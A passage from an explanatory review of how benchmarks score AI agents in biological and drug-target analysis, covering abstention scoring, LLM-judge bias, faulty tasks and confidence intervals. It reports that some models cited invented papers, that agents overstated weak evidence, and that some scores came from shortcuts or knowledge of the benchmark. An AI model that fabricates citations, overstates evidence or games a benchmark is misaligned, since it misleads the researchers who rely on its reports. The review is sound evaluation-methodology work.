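- Non-SL: it concluded that this would not happen.
- Abstain: it stated that the evidence was insufficient or inconclusive.
- Failed: it returned no substantive analysis, for example because its code had crashed.

Separating the last two classes matters because an agent that crashes has not shown caution. In another set of tasks, the agent had to pick the best of five candidate targets, and the judge also had a class for cases where the agent examined all five and rejected them.

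Sui and colleagues calculated accuracy as

correct answers / (all answers − abstentions).

This formula excludes abstentions and counts failures as errors. Used alone, it is another scheme that rewards abstaining. Suppose one agent answers 100 claims and gets 60 right, and another answers only 10 and gets 8 right. The second has the higher accuracy, 80% to 60%, and could reach 100% by answering only the claim it was most sure of.

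For this reason, Sui and colleagues also report how often each system abstained. A version of Medea that only searched the literature abstained on 77.6% of the target-picking tasks. GPT-4o on its own abstained on 1.8% and named the wrong target 69.2% of the time.

Which agent is better depends on the penalty for errors as well as on these two figures. With a one-point penalty per error, the first agent in the invented example scores 60 − 40 = 20 points and the second scores 8 − 2 = 6. With a four-point penalty, the first scores −100 and the second scores 0.

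With this formula, accuracy also depends on how the judge classifies hedged answers. Suppose an agent gives 50 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 hedged ones such as "there is little sign of an interaction". If the judge classifies those 20 as abstentions, the accuracy is 50/80 = 62.5%. If it classifies them as "non-SL" and all 20 pairs are SL, the accuracy is 50/100 = 50%.

Accuracy on the gene pairs also needs a baseline. Sui and colleagues report 265 lethal and 1,591 non-lethal pairs, but elsewhere they describe making two non-lethal pairs for each lethal one. An agent that called every pair non-lethal would score 86% with the first mix and 67% with the second.

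### How well judges agree with experts

The methods section of *Medea* does not report how often the judge agreed with experts. Sorting answers into four classes is a fairly simple reading task, easier than judging the quality of an analysis, so the agreement may well be high.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports how closely LLM judges agreed with experts when scoring an assistant that designs molecules at AstraZeneca. Five experts and several LLM judges scored 30 of the assistant's answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within scope. Agreement was 1 for identical scores, 0.5 for scores one step apart and 0 for opposite scores. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.80 against the experts' majority vote, and 0.86 after the team added examples of expert scores to the judge's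 prompt. Both averages come from only ten answers.

The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three qualities. A judge can't be very accurate on a quality that experts can't agree on, so questions with clearer answers, such as whether the agent tested the right cell type, are better for a benchmark.

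The judge, Gemini, was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they disagreed on completeness, and more generous in all four where they disagreed on clarity. It rated an answer consisting only of a software error message as "clear". It also scored correct refusals of dangerous requests as incomplete, because they contained none of the expected information.

Granqvist and colleagues list three known biases of LLM judges, which tend to favour longer answers, be swayed by the order in which they see the answers, and prefer their own output. In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three LLM judges, which agreed with human experts about 94% of the time on a subset of tasks. But the models tended to give their own output higher scores when judging whether an agent had looked up software documentation at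 the right moments. The team therefore combined the judges' scores, weighted at 80%, with expert scores, weighted at 20%.

That correction leaves most of the bias in place. If a judge adds 0.10 to its own score, the combined score is still 0.08 too high. All three judges were among the eight models tested, including Grok 3 beta, which came first overall. Grok's lead is probably real, because it also completed the most tasks, and task completion did not depend on a judge's opinion. Using judges from outside the tested group would have removed this doubt.

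Two judges can agree on most decisions and still rank agents differently. In Gumus's benchmark, two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of decisions about the main set of answers. But in a smaller set, the second judge penalized 43% of answers for citing an irrelevant source, while the first penalized 1%. On the main set, the second judge's scores separated three pairs of agents, but none when this penalty was removed. The first judge's scores were too close to rank any pair with or without the penalty.

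Gumus also tested the criteria by sending the judge empty answers. For 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge treated an empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing. This check takes little effort, and any benchmark with an LLM judge could use it. Gumus has not yet compared the judges with physicians, so it is unclear which of the two judges is closer to expert opinion.

### Right conclusions with invented papers

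A benchmark that scores only the verdict can give credit to a model whose evidence is worthless. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) scored verdicts and evidence separately in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*. They gave eight language models 17 claims of the form "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims to be supported. A model that accepted a claim also had to cite three papers, with a link, the abstract and a supporting quotation for each. Two people then checked whether each paper existed and whether it supported the claim.

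| Model | Correct conclusions, of 17 | Papers cited | Papers that exist | Papers that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "supported" | 11 | | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 |

Always answering "supported" gets 11 of the 17 claims right, or 65%. Five of the eight models got 12 right, accepting all 11 supported claims and five of the six unsupported ones.

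The models ranked very differently on conclusions than on evidence. Llama 4 Maverick had the most correct conclusions but cited only one paper that supported its claim, so at least ten of its 11 correct acceptances had no valid evidence. Mistral had as many correct conclusions as Gemini Pro, but every paper Mistral cited was invented. GPT-4o had the fewest correct conclusions but by far the most genuine quotations, seven of the 17 that the annotators could check.

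A model that invents a citation may still have had a basis for its conclusion. According to their output, several of these models had not searched the web, so the task partly tested their recall of references, which is hard even for someone who knows the subject. A model may have learned that poor circulation causes foot ulcers without retaining the source. But someone who asked for evidence would have received nothing usable.

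These are older models, and agents with search tools now make this mistake far less often. In Gumus's benchmark, only 10 of nearly 900 answers cited a source that the agent had not retrieved. Overstatement was more common, and a benchmark that scored only the direction of the effect would have missed it. When the four agents could find the relevant review, they got the direction right in 93% to 97% of runs. But in 19% to 33% of runs, the wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, and most of those answers were too confident. They typically rated the evidence as low-certainty and then stated the effect as fact.

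### Whether the reasons should count

One argument for scoring only the verdict is that it is cheap and objective. A program can compare thousands of verdicts with the answer key in seconds, and it gives the same result every time. It also avoids the bias that a language model judge can have toward long answers or its own answers.

Scoring the verdict also doesn't favor one method over another. Liu and colleagues partly score an agent's code by its similarity to a reference script, so an agent that finds a different but equally valid analysis loses points. Their results also show that a good plan doesn't guarantee success. One combination of agent and model matched the best systems on plan quality, but its success rate on the tasks was 66% lower. An agent's written explanation also may not describe how it reached its verdict.

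Benchmarks have reason to grade the analysis because a correct verdict without support does not reliably predict whether the agent's next verdict will be correct. Suppose an agent analyses 40% of claims properly, gets all of those right and accepts the rest without checking them. On a set like Ahmed's, where 65% of the claims are true, it would score 40% + 60% × 0.65 = 79%. If only 10% of the claims were true, it would score 46%. Two agents in DrugTargetWorld scored 75 with a similar shortcut, only screening for correlations.

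Grading the steps also shows developers what to fix. Granqvist and colleagues found that the AstraZeneca assistant had run exactly the right tools for 63 of 70 questions, but that 33 of those answers were still incomplete. The assistant had usually left results out of its final answer, a problem that better analysis tools would not have fixed.

A program can do many of these checks without an LLM judge. It can confirm that a cited paper exists, that the agent opened the data table it describes, and that rerunning the agent's code gives the reported p-value. Gumus switched to a program for detecting unretrieved citations because the LLM judge had produced both false positives and false negatives. Deciding whether a test was relevant to the claim still takes judgement, and agreement with experts most needs measuring there.

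Benchmark makers who grade both the verdict and the reasons should publish the share of answers with a correct verdict and, separately, the share with a correct verdict and proper support. If they combine everything into one score, they have to set a penalty for bad citations, and that penalty can outweigh the points for a correct verdict. In Gumus's scheme, an answer earns 3 points for the correct direction and loses 6 for citing a source the agent didn't retrieve. All ten answers with such a citation failed, although in eight of them the agent had only mistyped the number of a paper it had retrieved.

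## Faulty tasks and small samples

A benchmark with a good scoring rule can still give misleading results if some of its tasks are faulty or it has too few tasks.

### Four kinds of faulty task

A task is faulty if its ground truth is wrong, its instructions omit something the agent needs, its grader rejects correct answers, or its data cannot support the expected answer. The table gives an example of each from two benchmarks of scientific data analysis, BixBench and ScienceAgentBench. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the examples of incomplete instructions and a faulty grader. The other two come from an audit in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

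| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong ground truth | A question about the BCG vaccine asks how severe participants' COVID-19 was. The official answer uses each person's worst adverse event of any kind, including reactions at the injection site. |
| Incomplete instructions | A question asks which genes differ in activity between people with an ASXL1-related disease and controls. The official analysis also adjusts for sex, which the question does not mention. |
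| Faulty grader | A task asks for drugs as SMILES strings, a text code for chemical structures. The grading program looks for the drug name "Foscarnet". |
| Inadequate data | A question concerns the DNA of the zebra finch, but the file of zebra finch chromosome lengths is a copy of the jackdaw's. |

Faulty tasks limit the score a perfect agent can reach. If three of a benchmark's 50 negatives are actually true claims, an agent that judges every claim correctly will have a measured Type I error rate of 6%. A fault can also affect a whole set of tasks. Siu and colleagues, for example, had to correct the way they chose their negatives.

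### How BenchGuard audits a benchmark

Tu and colleagues released BenchGuard in April 2026 to find such faults with a language model. For each task, the model receives the instructions, the reference solution (the makers' own analysis code), the grading program and a description of the software environment. It then follows six steps:

1. It works out what the instructions ask for.
2. It reads the reference solution line by line to check that the code does this.
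3. It checks whether the grading program accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. It looks for choices that the instructions should have specified, such as a cutoff, but ignores details that an agent could find by opening the files.
5. It looks for missing software and wrong file locations.
6. It merges duplicates, treating two findings as one if a single correction would fix both.

Each finding cites the evidence for the fault, and a person then decides whether the fault is real.

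ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks, which its makers and nine subject experts had checked before BenchGuard found 12 defects in them. The makers confirmed all 12. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grading program. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another.

The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 of the 12 defects from the task files alone. This doesn't show what share of all defects BenchGuard catches, because the 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits, which can't include a defect that it always misses.

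BixBench provides a better test, because experts had reviewed 50 of its questions independently of BenchGuard. They revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of them (54%). Five models together identified 20 (83%), at a cost of $14.38. The abstract gives only the 83%, but a benchmark maker who runs a single model should expect to find about half of such issues or fewer. The five models' total also depends on the LLM judge that matched findings to issues, and fell to 19 and 17 with two other judges.

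The five models produced 383 findings, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's issue. Another 24 pointed to strong contradictions in five tasks that the experts had not flagged. The remaining two thirds were mostly findings of little use, such as general complaints about grading or objections to defensible methods. Sorting the unmatched findings took less than an hour.

### BixBench before and after revision

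The research organisation FutureHouse and its collaborators released BixBench in 2025. Its current version has 205 questions about real biological data sets, on subjects from gene activity to evolution. Most of the questions are not about drug targets, but they require analyses similar to those an agent would need to test a target hypothesis.

| Date | Questions | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
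| 2025 | Original version | Frontier agents | About 17–21% |
| February 2026 | Full benchmark | Biomni Lab | 52.2% |
| February 2026 | 50 verified questions | Biomni Lab | 88.7% |
| April 2026 | 50 verified questions | GPT-5.5 with added scientific skills | 98.0% |
| September 2026 | Full benchmark | Bioinfoysis with Kimi-K2.6 | 82.4% |

The verified set comes from Phylo, the company that makes Biomni Lab and employs several of BenchGuard's developers. According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), some official answers were wrong because the analysis had used the wrong file or normalised data that were already normalised. Phylo removed some questions and revised others.

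Biomni Lab's score rose by 36.5 percentage points, but revising 17 of 50 questions can raise a score by at most 34 points, so some of the gain must come from which questions Phylo kept. All four agents that Phylo tested improved by more than 20 points, so the faults had made every agent look worse, but their ranking stayed the same.

The 82.4% score for Bioinfoysis also needs caution. Shao and colleagues, who built the system, revised 67 of the 205 questions after their audit. Bioinfoysis had matched the official answer on 169 questions, so at least 31 of those matches were on questions the team later revised. The agent's instructions also included the team's notes on BixBench's unusual conventions, so the score may partly reflect knowledge of the benchmark. With GPT-5.5, the system got 46 of the 67 revised questions right (68.7%).

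*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of BixBench, asks agents to reproduce 138 results from 20 published studies. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. The benchmark tells agents which methods to use, so the grader is less likely to reject a valid alternative, but it no longer tests whether an agent can choose a method. It also inherits any mistakes in the original studies.

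### What an automated audit misses

All five BenchGuard models missed one of the 24 issues that experts had identified in BixBench, a question that used the phrase "frequency ratio" without explaining that it meant the proportion of one particular strain. The models did better at finding contradictions between files. In another task, all five detected that the reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the expert reviewers had not flagged.

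An audit that compares a benchmark's files is weakest when they all contain the same mistake. Suppose the instructions, reference solution and grader were all written as if PBK were the target of the cancer drug OTS964. Comparing them would reveal no contradiction, and only someone who knew about the later experiments that identified CDK11 as the target would spot the error.

Experts can also disagree about whether a task is faulty. In DepMap's data, a more negative gene-effect score means that cancer cells need the gene more. GPT-5.5's only error on the 50 verified questions came from using these scores without reversing the sign. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* describes this as "not a clear analytical failure", but Phylo treats misreading the direction of such scores as a real gap in biological knowledge. Phylo's view is more convincing if a question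 asks how much cells need a gene, because a research team that got the direction wrong could choose the wrong target. GPT-5.5's answer is reasonable if the question asks only for a correlation with the scores in the file.

Shao and colleagues argue that complex tasks need several reviewers, since an expert in computing may not notice a poor comparison and a biologist may not be able to rerun the code. At least one reviewer should not have helped write the task, because its writers already know the assumptions they forgot to state. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent outside experts 82 of the 129 problems in its benchmark of simulated genetic data.

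Reviewers should also examine tasks that agents pass. Phylo started from the agents' failures, which is an efficient way to find correct answers marked wrong but misses wrong answers marked right. After ScienceAgentBench's developers corrected its tasks, four of the five scores that Tu and colleagues list rose and one fell.

### What 20 positives can show

Sound tasks can still be too few. POPPER had a power of 0.58 on TargetVal's 20 positives. If these were a random sample of similar claims, its power on all such claims could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

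(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured power, *n* is the number of claims and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.58 and *n* = 20, the interval is (0.676 ± 0.237) / 1.192, or about 0.37 to 0.77, so the agent might miss most true claims or accept about three quarters of them.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small benchmarks. In their simulations, the usual formula gave intervals that were too narrow even with 100 questions. If an agent accepts all 20 positives, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

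The same calculation for POPPER's Type I error rate, 8.2% on 50 negatives, gives an interval of about 3% to 19%, so we cannot confirm from this benchmark that the true rate is below the 10% target.

Comparisons between agents are even less certain, because both scores could be off. With 20 positives and one run each, a difference between two agents typically has to be about 30 percentage points to be statistically clear. By this standard, POPPER with Claude Sonnet 3.5 (58% power) is not clearly ahead of POPPER with Llama 3.3 (52%), GPT-4o (39%) or o1 (34%). Its lead over CodeGen with o1 (25%) is just large enough, and its lead over ReAct (1%) is clear.

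If two agents have power near 50% and each is tested on its own set of claims, a study needs about 390 positives per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in power.

### Repeated runs and related claims

POPPER's 0.58 is an average over five runs. Huang and colleagues report it as 0.580 ± 0.125, where 0.125 is the standard deviation between runs. This measures how much the result changes when the same test is repeated, not how much it would change with different claims.

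Five runs on 20 claims are not equivalent to one run on 100 claims. If an agent accepts the ZAP70 claim every time, the fifth acceptance adds no information about how it would judge another gene. Repeated runs do reduce the effect of random variation in the agent's verdicts. If every claim had the same 58% chance of acceptance on each run, the interval for the average would be 0.48 to 0.67. If the agent always gave the same verdict on each claim, the interval would be 0.37 to 0.77. The true interval lies between these two, and calculating it requires the verdict on each claim in each run.

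On TxBench-PP, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Pi harness passed 178 of 300 runs on 100 tasks. Treating the runs as independent would give a confidence interval of 53.8% to 64.9% for the pass rate. Le and colleagues calculated the interval across tasks and got 51.1% to 67.6%, about one and a half times as wide. The 300 runs gave about as much information as 140 independent ones.

Different claims can also share a source of error. An agent that misreads the table for ZAP70 may get every claim about ZAP70 wrong, and one that misunderstands a disease may fail on all its targets. If each group contains *m* claims and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

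effective number of claims = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Twenty claims about five genes, four per gene, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only 20 / 2.5 = 8 independent claims.

The 205 questions in BixBench come from about 60 analyses, so many of them share data files. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups. According to *evalci* (2026), these can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is unreliable when the sample is small, and that a Bayesian model of the groups worked better.

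TargetVal's claims concern different genes but only two traits. Adding 100 more genes would give a more precise estimate for those traits but would not show how well an agent judges claims about Alzheimer's disease.

### Comparing agents on the same claims

A comparison of two agents is more precise when both judge the same claims, because a claim that is hard for both lowers both scores. In this invented example, agents A and B judge the same 100 positives.

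| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 48 | 12 |
| A rejects | 2 | 38 |

Of 100 claims, A accepts 60 and B accepts 50, a difference of 10 percentage points. An analysis that uses only these totals gives a 95% interval from −4 to 24 points, so the two could be equally good. A paired analysis uses the 14 claims on which they disagree, of which A accepts 12 and B accepts 2. This narrows the interval to 3–17 points, which is good evidence that A has more power.

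Pairing narrows the interval less when agents often disagree. If A alone accepted 30 claims and B alone accepted 20, the difference would still be 10 points, but the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one.

In TxBench-PP, this approach detected differences that were not clear from the overlapping intervals for individual agents. On the same tasks and with the same GPT models, the Pi harness scored 5.5 points higher than Codex, with an interval of 1.2 to 9.8.

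Since power means little without the Type I error rate, the negatives need the same paired comparison.

### Passing on average and passing every time

An agent with an average pass rate of 60% might pass the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might have a 60% chance of passing each task. In the first case, a user could learn which kinds of task to trust it with. In the second, no single answer would be reliable.

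Most agents fall between having the same chance of passing every task and getting the same result each time they attempt a given task. If Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi had had a 59.3% chance on every TxBench-PP task, it would have passed about 21 of the 100 tasks on all three attempts and about 93 at least once. It actually passed 41 on all three attempts and 72 at least once, so it consistently passed some tasks and failed others.

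Agents can rank differently by average score than by the number of tasks they pass every time. GPT-5.5 in Codex had a higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 in Pi (47.3% against 44.7%), but it passed 26 tasks every time, while Claude passed 30.

Reliability can also drop on harder problems. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports five attempts at each problem. Among problems that human experts could solve, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% of the ones it solved at least once in four or more attempts. Among problems the experts could not solve, the figure was 44%, again counting only those the model solved at least once. The second figure is imprecise because the harder set has only 23 problems, but the drop is large.

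The share of tasks an agent passes every time depends on the number of attempts, since each extra attempt is another chance to fail. A figure from three attempts is not comparable with one from five. For false target claims, the number the agent accepted at least once is also useful, because a company that runs the agent repeatedly and acts on any acceptance will be misled by all of them.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

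A reader can check for these problems only if the benchmark's makers publish enough detail:

- The numbers of positives and negatives, and how many different genes, diseases and data sets they cover.
- The agent's verdict on every claim in every run, which lets readers calculate paired comparisons and reliability for themselves.
- What each error bar measures. A "±" may describe variation between runs, uncertainty about the choice of claims, or both.
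- The instructions, data, reference solution and grading program for each task. If publishing them would leak the answers, outside auditors can examine them privately. OpenAI, for example, has released ten GeneBench-Pro problems and plans to give 50 to an independent testing company.
- Who reviewed the tasks, how many they checked, and whether any reviewer works for a company whose agent is in the comparison.
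- Every task that the makers removed or changed after seeing agents' results, with the reason and the scores before and after on the same set of tasks.
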